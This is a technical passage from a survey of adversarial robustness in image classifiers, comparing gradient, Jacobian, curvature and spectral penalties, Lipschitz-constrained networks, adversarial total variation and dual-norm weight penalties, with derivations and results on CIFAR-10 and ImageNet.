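Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, derive the rule this way and note that, for ℓ∞ attacks, the fast gradient sign method produces the change that reaches this maximum. Adding the gradient's dual norm to the loss should therefore have about the same effect as adversarial training with a one-step attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) compared the two experimentally and found an excellent match.

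The rule can be badly wrong for larger attacks, even in logistic regression. Suppose an example has a signed score of 5 and the attacker can lower it by 5. The loss rises from 0.007 to 0.69, but the rule predicts a rise to only 0.04, because the loss curve is almost flat at a score of 5.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what a small gradient has to be combined with. They use a loss that is negative when the classifier is right, namely the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct one. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the linear approximation can underestimate this loss for changes of size up to ε. No attack within the budget succeeds if

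$$-L(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

The correct class therefore needs a large lead, and the loss must be both flat and close to linear around the input. Shrinking the gradient and the lead together does not make the classifier more robust, as happened when Shafahi and colleagues used label smoothing alone. If a method flattens the loss only at the training images, ω(ε) stays large, and attacks that follow the gradient may then miss nearby errors.

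### Penalising the gradient of the loss

Drucker and LeCun introduced gradient penalties in the early 1990s to improve generalisation. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tried the idea as a defence, with the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient as the penalty. Finlay and Oberman use the dual norm of the attack:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*^2\Big]$$

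Training with this penalty normally requires differentiating twice, once with respect to the pixels to get the gradient and again with respect to the weights to shrink it. Finlay and Oberman avoid this for ℓ2 by measuring the loss again a short distance h away, in the direction d of the gradient, and penalising ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)². They use a similar formula for ℓ∞. The table shows their error rates on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, taking the most successful of four attacks for each image.

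| Training | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

At the small budget, the stronger penalty comes within two points of adversarial training in half the time. At 8/255, it is almost 13 points behind the network trained against that budget. Finlay and Oberman put the gap at about 5%, but that is true only for the network trained against the smaller budget.

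They also used their inequality to estimate an upper limit on robust error, estimating ω(ε) from samples. For the strongly penalised network at 8/255, the estimated limit was 55.3%, below the 58.7% error that the attacks achieved. The inequality is sound, but nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a large network, so the estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) achieved the best result for a gradient penalty in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They penalised the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient in a vision transformer for ImageNet and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

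| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training (ε = 4/255) | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalised network was trained without attacked images, and each training step took 63% as long as a step of adversarial training with a three-step attack. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 points. The gap to adversarial training widened with the budget, as the first-order rule suggests, but stayed below ten points at every budget up to 32/255. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the accuracy under attack, since the figures in the table come from AutoAttack.

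Earlier attempts had done much worse on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the activation function, the non-linear function each hidden unit applies to its input. In a 50-layer residual network with ReLU, the penalty gave 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and also ruined accuracy on clean images. With GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, it gave 30.0%, close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. The gradient of a ReLU network with respect to its input jumps when units switch on or off. The derivative of the penalty leaves out these jumps, so it gives gradient descent little guidance.

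Finlay and Oberman's networks also used ReLU and still gained a good deal of robustness. This may be because their two-point formula compares the loss at separate inputs and so picks up some of the jumps between them. The optimiser also matters, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes to the gradients.

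They also tried a penalty on the gradient's direction instead of its size. The penalty is lower when the gradients of the network's class scores are concentrated on the edges in the image, where brightness changes sharply. Training with this penalty alone gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% for ordinary training. The first-order rule does not predict this gain, because the penalty contains no term for the gradient's norm.

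### From one gradient to the whole Jacobian

The gradient of the loss describes how a single combination of the outputs, which depends on the label, changes with the input. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. A Jacobian penalty adds the size of this matrix to the loss, usually measured by the sum of its squared entries or its spectral norm.

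TRADES is closely related to such a penalty. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus a coefficient β times the largest difference an attack can cause between the predictions on the clean and attacked image. Helland and VanHoudnos showed that, for small attacks, this difference is approximately a squared norm of the Jacobian, with weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. When they set β to 10,000, the network labelled every CIFAR-10 image a ship. Any penalty on the response alone favours a constant function, because its slope is zero, and the ordinary loss has to counteract this.

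In their own comparison, networks with gradient and Jacobian penalties were more robust than undefended networks but less robust than adversarially trained ones, and had the lowest accuracy of the three groups on clean images. Training lasted only 15 passes through the data, which may have put the penalties at a disadvantage.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that one form of adversarial training is exactly a Jacobian penalty. The penalty is the operator norm

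$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)\,v\|_q$$

The ℓp-to-ℓq operator norm is the largest change in the outputs, measured in ℓq, that an input change of ℓp size 1 can cause if the network is linear. The spectral norm is the case p = q = 2.

The proof compares PGD with the power method, a standard way of finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Both repeatedly multiply a vector by J and then by its transpose. Suppose J stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and another by 2, and the starting vector is an equal mix of the two. One round changes the mix to 9:4, and five rounds change it to about 58:1. Roth and colleagues argue that gradient penalties and one-step training protect poorly against iterative attacks because they correspond to a single round. The later results on ImageNet suggest that this limitation matters less in smooth networks.

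The theorem requires a budget too small to switch any ReLU unit on or off, and it describes PGD in the limit of very large steps. It also assumes that the attacker maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and attacked outputs, for p and q equal to 1, 2 or ∞, so it does not cover the usual cross-entropy loss.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the equivalence held approximately at normal budgets. A network with a spectral penalty on its Jacobian was as robust to a ten-step PGD attack as an adversarially trained one. Both networks stayed close to linear around the test images, up to about the budget used in training. The penalty saves no time, however, because computing it takes as long as running the attack.

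### Curvature

Two networks can have the same gradient at an image and very different margins. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* includes a formula for this, which Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, restate. Let c be the distance of the score from zero, g the ℓ2 length of its gradient, and ν the largest curvature of the score in the direction of a mistake. If a quadratic function describes the score exactly, the smallest successful ℓ2 attack has a size of at least

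$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

For c = 1 and g = 1, this is close to 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24.

Curvature penalties estimate ν by comparing gradients at two nearby points. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) uses a penalty of the form

$$\gamma\,\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

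where z is a direction derived from the gradient. The extra cost is one more gradient per example, plus the differentiation through both. The resulting networks were nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones, and more complex attacks did not reveal gradient masking. The paper suggests that the remaining gap comes either from effects beyond second order or from poorly chosen values of γ and h.

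Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, tried to cover the gradient and the curvature with a single upper bound. They combined the two in a matrix H and multiplied it by a random Gaussian vector z. For ℓ∞ attacks on images with d pixel values, the penalty is

$$\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|_2$$

The factor d appears because Ma and colleagues replaced the ℓ∞ budget by an ℓ2 budget large enough to contain it. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this ℓ2 budget is 1.74, so the penalty also guards against many changes that the attacker cannot make.

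A more serious problem is that training can lower the penalty by making the model more confident without widening the margin. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability p and the label, and the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), so both approach zero as the model becomes confident in the right answer. In the earlier example with a score of 5, adding the second-order term raises the predicted worst-case loss from 0.04 to 0.12, still far below the true 0.69.

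Ma and colleagues therefore move the image by random noise and one gradient step before evaluating the penalty. With this change, SOAR greatly improved robustness to PGD on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers. It was still vulnerable to AutoAttack, so the PGD results overstate the protection.

In *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) search step by step for the worst case of the quadratic approximation instead of bounding it. They report that one step beat earlier gradient and curvature penalties, and that further steps gave strong robustness in much less time than adversarial training.

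### The curvature of activation functions

A network's curvature also depends on its activation function. Singla and colleagues write the matrix of second derivatives for a two-layer network with first-layer weights W and output weights a as

$$\nabla_x^2 f(x)=W^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(Wx)\odot a\big)\,W$$

where σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. They expected activation functions with low curvature to make adversarially trained networks more robust and less prone to overfitting. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network. SiLU, GELU and LiSHT are smooth activation functions.

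| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images, final | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | none (has a kink) | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |

Low curvature almost eliminates the late decline in test accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy is 7 points for SiLU and 33 for ReLU, but SiLU's gap is smaller because it fits the training images less well, not because it does better on new ones. On CIFAR-100, SiLU ended training 5.5 points ahead of ReLU, but their best checkpoints were practically equal. Low curvature therefore has much the same regularising effect as early stopping, and it adds no overhead.

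Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a much wider range, using adjustable functions such as

$$\sigma_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

whose largest second derivative is α/2. SiLU is the case α = 1. With three methods of adversarial training, two architectures and two datasets, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. All the smooth functions in the table are below that range, and their best test accuracy rises with curvature, as Yu and colleagues' results would predict. However, Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be chance.

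Their explanation for the decline above 10 concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. α does not limit which functions a network can compute, because multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by α and dividing its output weight by α turns SiLU into σ_α. α must therefore work by changing which solution training reaches, as the implicit bias of gradient descent does.

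### Spectral penalties on the layers

Spectral penalties avoid the input altogether and bound the slope through the layers. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. Yoshida and Miyato proposed the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\sigma(W_l)^2$$

where σ(W_l) is the spectral norm of layer l. It is cheap, because one round of the power method per training step is usually enough and the result does not depend on the training examples.

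The bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound on the pair is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged. A global bound also depends on slopes in regions without data. Roth and colleagues point out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant within each class and change sharply between classes, and a global penalty would discourage those sharp changes.

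They tested this penalty on CIFAR-10, choosing its strength so that accuracy on clean images matched that of adversarial training. The penalty hardly changed the Jacobian's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions) and did not make the network substantially more robust. The spectral penalty on the Jacobian at the training images succeeded on the same architecture, so the place where a penalty measures the slope matters.

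Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, apply the layer penalty to every layer except the last. They had in mind networks that first learn a general representation Φ(x) of the input and later receive a new final layer for each task. If w_c and w_k are the final-layer weights for the correct class and a wrong one, the smallest ℓ2 attack that produces the wrong class has a size of at least

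$$\frac{(w_c-w_k)\cdot\Phi(x)}{\|w_c-w_k\|_2\;\max\|\nabla\Phi\|_2}$$

where the maximum covers all inputs within the attacker's reach. Doubling the final-layer weights leaves this bound unchanged, so shrinking them does not help. In a small network with eight hidden units, the penalty on all layers mostly shrank the final layer and barely moved the decision boundary, while the penalty on the representation widened the margin.

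In MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty on the representation increased the distance to the nearest error more than the penalty on all layers did, and reduced accuracy less. The advantage remained when Yang and colleagues discarded the final layer and trained a new one without a penalty. They measured distances with a black-box ℓ2 attack, which can overestimate them, and compared these networks only with other regularised and unregularised ones, so the results do not show how close the method comes to adversarial training.

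The representation penalty can also be lowered without improving the bound. Halving all the features halves both Φ and its slope, which leaves the bound unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a later layer can undo such a rescaling, which would restore the original scores. As with weight decay in a linear classifier, the penalty can help only by changing which boundary training selects.

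### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Some designers build a Lipschitz bound into the network instead of adding a penalty. As with Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks, the bound and the output scores together certify which predictions are safe. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such networks and stresses that this guarantee needs only one ordinary evaluation. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026), so designers work with an upper bound, K.

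Most of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, to keep K from being too loose. Each layer then has a spectral norm of 1 and stretches all directions equally, so the mismatch between layers in the example above cannot occur. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, and most networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters.

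Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with orthogonal weight matrices and one to two billion parameters. An ordinary gradient step would make a matrix non-orthogonal, so they multiply it by a small rotation instead. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of a series approximate the rotation accurately, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. Cutting the series short leaves small errors that accumulate, so once per pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

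Convolutions were another obstacle. Hu and colleagues proved that, when images wrap around at the edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks, and the gains continued as the models grew.

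The ℓ2 budget of 1 in this guarantee is small. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels moves each value by only about 0.66/255. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 4/255 can have an ℓ2 size of about 6. The certificates therefore give little assurance against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most adversarial training experiments.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, bound the whole network at once with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. This is more accurate than multiplying separate bounds for each layer, but the program grows too large for big networks. They replaced it with smaller constraints on each layer, projected onto random low-dimensional subspaces, and report competitive accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with much better Lipschitz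 bounds.

Even when the Lipschitz bound is fixed, the choice of loss affects robustness. Many losses divide the outputs by a temperature τ before computing probabilities, and *LiST* points out that this is the same as multiplying the Lipschitz constant by 1/τ. A small τ lets a 1-Lipschitz network reach a low loss with narrow margins, while a large τ makes training continue to widen them. This may partly explain why Prach and Lampert's architecture reached high ordinary accuracy with one loss and high certified accuracy with another.

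### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

All the penalties that start from the first-order rule lose accuracy as ε grows. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray found a counterpart in 2023 that is exact for any budget and does not need a linear model. It applies to two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and to the loss |u(x) − y|, where the classifier's output u(x) lies between 0 and 1. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, describe the result and its later extensions. Adversarial training is equivalent to minimising

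$$\mathbb{E}\,|u(x)-y|+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)$$

The second term contains the adversarial total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\left[\int\Big(\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}u(x+\delta)-u(x)\Big)d\rho_0+\int\Big(u(x)-\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}u(x+\delta)\Big)d\rho_1\right]$$

ρ₀ and ρ₁ describe the distribution of inputs in each class. The first integral measures how far an attacker can raise the output on examples of class 0, and the second measures how far the attacker can lower it on examples of class 1. If u only takes the values 0 and 1, an example contributes only if the classifier labels it correctly and the attacker can flip that label within the budget. In that case, ε·TV_ε equals the boundary error of Zhang and colleagues.

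The new form helps because, as ε shrinks, the total variation TV_ε approaches the length of the decision boundary, with stretches through dense data counting for more. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and both classes are equally common near the boundary. For ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.01, a straight boundary of length 1 has a boundary error of about 1%, and a winding one of length 3 has about 3%. For ℓ∞ attacks, a diagonal stretch counts 1.41 times as much as a horizontal or vertical one of the same length. Adversarial training therefore favours short boundaries that avoid dense regions, whereas ordinary training does not distinguish between boundaries that fit equally well.

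The reformulated problem is convex if u can be any function, and Bungert, García Trillos and Murray used it to prove that a best classifier exists. A neural network's output is not a convex function of its weights, so training one remains hard. Bungert and Schmitt add that the inner maximum has no well-defined derivative when several attacks are equally damaging, which most practitioners ignore. They derived a dual formula for TV_ε as a first step towards algorithms that handle this properly.

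### Weight decay and the budget in the same limit

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to two-layer ReLU networks trained on finite data. Their objective is the training loss plus ε·TV_ε plus weight decay of strength λ. They studied what happens as ε and λ shrink to zero while the numbers of examples and hidden units grow.

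Dividing the objective by ε shows what to expect. Any excess of the loss over its minimum is divided by an ever smaller number, so in the limit only classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss remain. The other two terms decide between them. Lunk and colleagues proved that, along a subsequence, the trained networks converge to a classifier f that minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\rho(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},\qquad \alpha=\lim\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}$$

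among those with the lowest expected loss, where ρ is the density of the inputs. The first term is the average dual norm of the gradient, here the gradient of the classifier's output. The second, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay cost of any two-layer network, of any width, that computes the same function up to a constant. Two cancelling units with weights of 10 and −10 add nothing to it. In this limit, weight decay therefore becomes a penalty on the function as well.

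For a linear classifier, the two terms add up to ‖w‖\* + α‖w‖₂. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this is 1 + α for classifier A from the linear example, which has a single weight of 1, and 20 + α for classifier B, which has 400 weights of 0.05. The difference comes from the gradient term, since the weight decay term is α for both. In the limit, only the ratio of λ to ε matters. Halving both leaves α unchanged, while halving only ε doubles the weight on complexity relative to the gradient.

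The theorem needs α to be positive and finite. If λ shrinks much more slowly than ε, the gradient term drops out and only weight decay matters. The opposite case, where weight decay vanishes first, is still open. The budget must also shrink slowly enough that both of these quantities go to zero, for n examples and m hidden units:

$$\frac{\log^{3/2} n}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt m}$$

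One valid choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives α = 1. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, ε would be about 7/255, close to the usual budget. But the first quantity would then be about 6, and getting it below 1 would take more than roughly 25 trillion examples. The theorem describes a trend as n goes to infinity and gives no guarantee for datasets of realistic size.

The loss must grow at most linearly with the score, as cross-entropy and |f(x) − y| do. With cross-entropy, the objective is only a variant of adversarial training, similar to TRADES. The proof also assumes that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm reaches the lowest expected loss and that the data cover the whole input region. Under these assumptions, only one function minimises the expected cross-entropy, so the two penalty terms do not affect the solution in the limit. With |f(x) − y|, they affect it only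 where both classes are equally likely, as in a region of Lunk and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration. Real training sets leave the function undetermined over far more of the input space, and there the theorem is only a guide to what the penalties do.

Its proof covers classification into two classes by networks with one hidden layer. The proof concerns the best solution of the training problem, which gradient descent may not find. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to more classes and to deep residual networks. The theory needed to extend it to other deep networks does not yet exist.

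Their experiments show part of the predicted effect in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and made the gradients sparser, even at small budgets that hardly affected accuracy. On a second measure, Hoyer sparsity, neither weight decay nor training against ℓ2 attacks made the gradients sparser, which suggests that the effect comes from the attack's norm. They kept λ fixed while varying ε, so the experiments do not test the predicted role of their ratio.

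## Matching the penalty to the attack

A designer who adds a weight penalty to adversarial training has to choose its norm. In 2024, Vilucchio and colleagues proposed penalising the weights in the dual of the attack's norm, which means using an ℓ1 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks.

For a linear classifier, adversarial training already puts the dual norm in the loss by subtracting ε‖w‖\* from every signed score, but this term only protects the training examples. The proposal is to use the same norm in a separate penalty, with the aim that a classifier that withstands attacks on the training examples also withstands them on new ones.

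### A model that can be solved exactly

Vilucchio and colleagues studied linear classifiers on artificial data. Each input consists of d independent values from a normal distribution with variance 1, and its label is the sign of w⋆·x, sometimes with noise, for a hidden weight vector w⋆. The learner has n examples and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\!\left(\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt d}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|^r$$

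where ℓ is the logistic loss. The exponent r sets the kind of penalty, with r = 2 for weight decay and r = 1 for an ℓ1 penalty. Take the earlier classifiers A, with one weight of 1, and B, with 400 weights of 0.05. Their penalties are equal at r = 2. B's is 4.5 times as large as A's at r = 1.5 and 20 times as large at r = 1.

The theory lets n and d grow together at a fixed ratio α = n/d. The randomness of the training set then averages out, and three numbers describe everything that matters about the trained weights ŵ:

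$$m=\frac{w_\star\cdot\hat w}{d},\qquad q=\frac{\|\hat w\|_2^2}{d},\qquad P=\frac{\|\hat w\|_{p^*}^{p^*}}{d}$$

Three numbers measure the overlap of ŵ with the true weights w⋆, the length of ŵ, and its size in the dual norm, whose exponent is p\*. The standard error depends only on the angle between ŵ and w⋆. Without label noise, it is that angle divided by 180°, so an angle of 36° gives an error of 20%.

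The boundary error depends on the same angle and on

$$u=\varepsilon\,\frac{P^{1/p^*}}{\sqrt q}$$

which is the drop an attacker can cause divided by the standard deviation of the score. The attacker can flip the label of any input whose score is within u standard deviations of zero. At u = 0.2, this is 16% of inputs. If the classifier has found the true direction, all of them count towards the boundary error. If it has learned nothing, half of them are wrong already and the boundary error is 8%.

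In these formulas, ε is a rescaled budget, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change each input value by up to ε/√d. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, that is about 0.006, compared with a standard deviation of 1. If the budget did not shrink with d, the attacker could flip almost every label predicted by a classifier with evenly spread weights. The factor multiplying ε in u is ‖ŵ‖₁/(√d‖ŵ‖₂), which is 1 when all weights are equal and 1/√d when only one weight is nonzero.

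One finds m, q and P by iteratively solving eight equations in eight unknowns, without training a classifier. Four depend on the loss and the label noise, and the other four on the penalty and the attack norm. Most earlier results of this kind allowed only ℓ2 penalties. Simulations with d = 1,000 agree well with the predictions. The equations describe the minimiser of the training objective, while *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* describes the path of stochastic gradient descent towards it for ℓ2 attacks.

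### Why the dual norm appears

The equations predict errors but do not show why one penalty does better than another. To explain this, Vilucchio and colleagues used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. To compute it, one draws random labels, finds the classifier in the class whose scores agree with them best, and averages this agreement over many draws. A class that fits random labels well can also fit noise, so its training error is a poor guide to its error on new data. In the adversarial version, each score is the worst one the attacker can produce.

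If the penalty restricts the weights to r(w) ≤ W², then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

$$E_{\text{robust}}\le \hat E_{\text{robust}}+2\,\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term on the right is the share of training examples whose signed score the attacker can push to 1 or below. The last term depends only on n and δ. The choice of penalty affects the complexity 𝔑, for which Vilucchio and colleagues proved

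$$\mathfrak R\;\le\; W\max_i\|x_i\|'\sqrt{\frac{2}{\sigma n}}\;+\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}\,\max_{r(w)\le W^2}\|w\|_*$$

The first term is the usual complexity without an attack. It depends on the size of the largest training input, measured in the dual of the penalty's norm (written ‖·‖′), and on σ, which measures how strongly the penalty curves. For weight decay, this term equals W times the largest ℓ2 length of a training input, divided by √n.

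The second term grows with ε and with the largest dual norm the penalty permits. It arises because the attacker lowers every score by the same amount, ε‖w‖\*. If the random labels include more −1s than +1s, this shift makes them easier to fit. The average of n random labels is typically about 1/√n away from zero, and the shift helps only when that average is negative, which explains the factor ½.

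Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett bounded the adversarial complexity of linear classifiers in 2019, and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri gave a version of the bound for any pair of ℓp norms in 2020. Vilucchio and colleagues added penalties weighted by a matrix.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, so limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights to W also limits the dual norm to W. Limiting the ℓ2 norm to W instead lets the dual norm reach W√d, when all d weights are equal in size. For images of 784 pixels, the second term is therefore 28 times as large under the ℓ2 limit.

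That comparison uses the same W for both limits, which favours ℓ1. Each limit must be loose enough to allow a good classifier, and if that classifier's weights are evenly spread, the ℓ1 limit must be much larger than the ℓ2 limit. Suppose every pixel is +1 or −1 and the task needs weights of ℓ2 length 1. The table gives both terms multiplied by √n. For ℓ1 limits, the first term uses the standard bound, which contains a factor √(2 ln 2d).

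| Weights the task needs | Limit | First term | Second term, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | ℓ2 norm up to 1 | 28 | 3.5 |
| One weight of 1 | ℓ1 norm up to 1 | 3.8 | 0.13 |
| 784 equal weights | ℓ2 norm up to 1 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 784 equal weights | ℓ1 norm up to 28 | 107 | 3.5 |

If one pixel decides the label, the ℓ1 limit lowers both terms. If all pixels matter equally, it doesn't lower the second term and almost quadruples the first. For tasks that need k equal weights, the ℓ1 bound is lower up to k = 53 without an attack and up to k = 63 at ε = 0.25. An attack therefore widens the range of tasks for which ℓ1 gives the lower bound, though only slightly in this example. Such bounds are loose, and Vilucchio and colleagues use theirs only as a qualitative guide.

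### From ℓ2 to ℓ1 as the attack grows

The exact equations show the same tendency. For ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.2 and noiseless labels, Vilucchio and colleagues compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties, each at its best strength. When the number of examples per input dimension, α, was small, ℓ1 had the lowest robust error. Across a grid of ε and α values, ℓ1 beat ℓ2 where ε was large and α was small.

The ℓ1 penalty's advantage comes from the boundary error, which goes to zero as α shrinks but approaches a positive constant under the other penalties. An ℓ1 penalty generally leaves no more non-zero weights than there are training examples, so ‖ŵ‖₁ is at most √n‖ŵ‖₂ and u is at most ε√α. An ℓ2 penalty keeps the weights spread over all inputs. The paper's own argument for the difference relies on exponents fitted to numerical solutions, so it is not a full proof.

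With almost no data, the ℓ1 penalty's advantage is worthless because the standard error is close to 50% under every penalty. At ε = 0.2, the formulas then give a robust error of about 50% for ℓ1 and 56% for ℓ2, but a classifier that gives every input the same label also gets 50%. The ℓ1 penalty is useful only when there is enough data to learn something, but not so much that the choice of penalty becomes unimportant.

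With as many examples as dimensions (α = 1), the best penalty exponent r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack budget ε grew, and at intermediate budgets some r between 1 and 2 beat both standard penalties. The dual norm is therefore the right choice for strong attacks. For weaker attacks, the right choice is a compromise between it and the penalty that suits the data when there is no attack.

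Under ℓ3/2 attacks, whose dual norm is ℓ3, the best penalty exponent moved towards 3 as ε grew. Larger exponents favour more even weights, so a general preference for sparse weights alone cannot explain the results.

When an attacker can change the inputs more in some directions than in others, the penalty should use the inverse of the matrix that defines the attacker's limit. If the attacker must keep √(δᵀΣδ) below ε, the dual norm is √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w). Suppose Σ is diagonal, with entries of 1 for half of the inputs and 2.5 for the other half, so the attacker can change the second half less. The table shows how three penalties, each scaled to an average coefficient of 1, change the two terms of the bound relative to weight decay when all inputs have equal variance.

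| Penalty | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted by Σ⁻¹ | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| Weighted by Σ | 1.11 | 1.32 |

Weighting the penalty by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the part of the robust error due to the attack but raises the ordinary part, so it should give the lowest total once ε is large enough. Vilucchio and colleagues report that it did have the lowest robust error in their simulations, and that its advantage grew with ε. However, their formula for the boundary error contains √(wᵀΣw), while their definition of the attack requires √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w), so the plotted results may be for the opposite weighting. Their proof of the bound does use the inverse.

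### Plentiful data

Both terms of the bound shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data the bound gives no reason to prefer any norm. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benefit of adversarial training can also vanish. If all inputs have the same variance and the attack is ℓ2, the effect of adversarial training on both standard and robust error shrinks at least as fast as 1/α. With unlimited data, ordinary and adversarial training then find weights that point in the same direction, and the size of the weights does not affect the predicted labels.

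The result changes when some features are easier to attack than others. For example, two independent inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 and true weights of 1 and 10 contribute equally to the score, but the attacker can disturb the second far more easily. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.1, the classifier with the true weights has a standard error of zero and a robust error of 52%. A classifier that ignores the second input has a standard error of 25% but a robust error of 29%. More data would not help the true classifier, because its weights are already correct.

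The designer must then choose which directions to protect. Tanner and colleagues used an ℓ2 penalty throughout and varied the shape of the training attack, which can differ from that of the test attack. They compared protecting the robust features, the fragile features, and all features equally. As the training attack concentrated more on fragile features, the boundary error fell and the standard error rose. Which effect was larger depended on the case.

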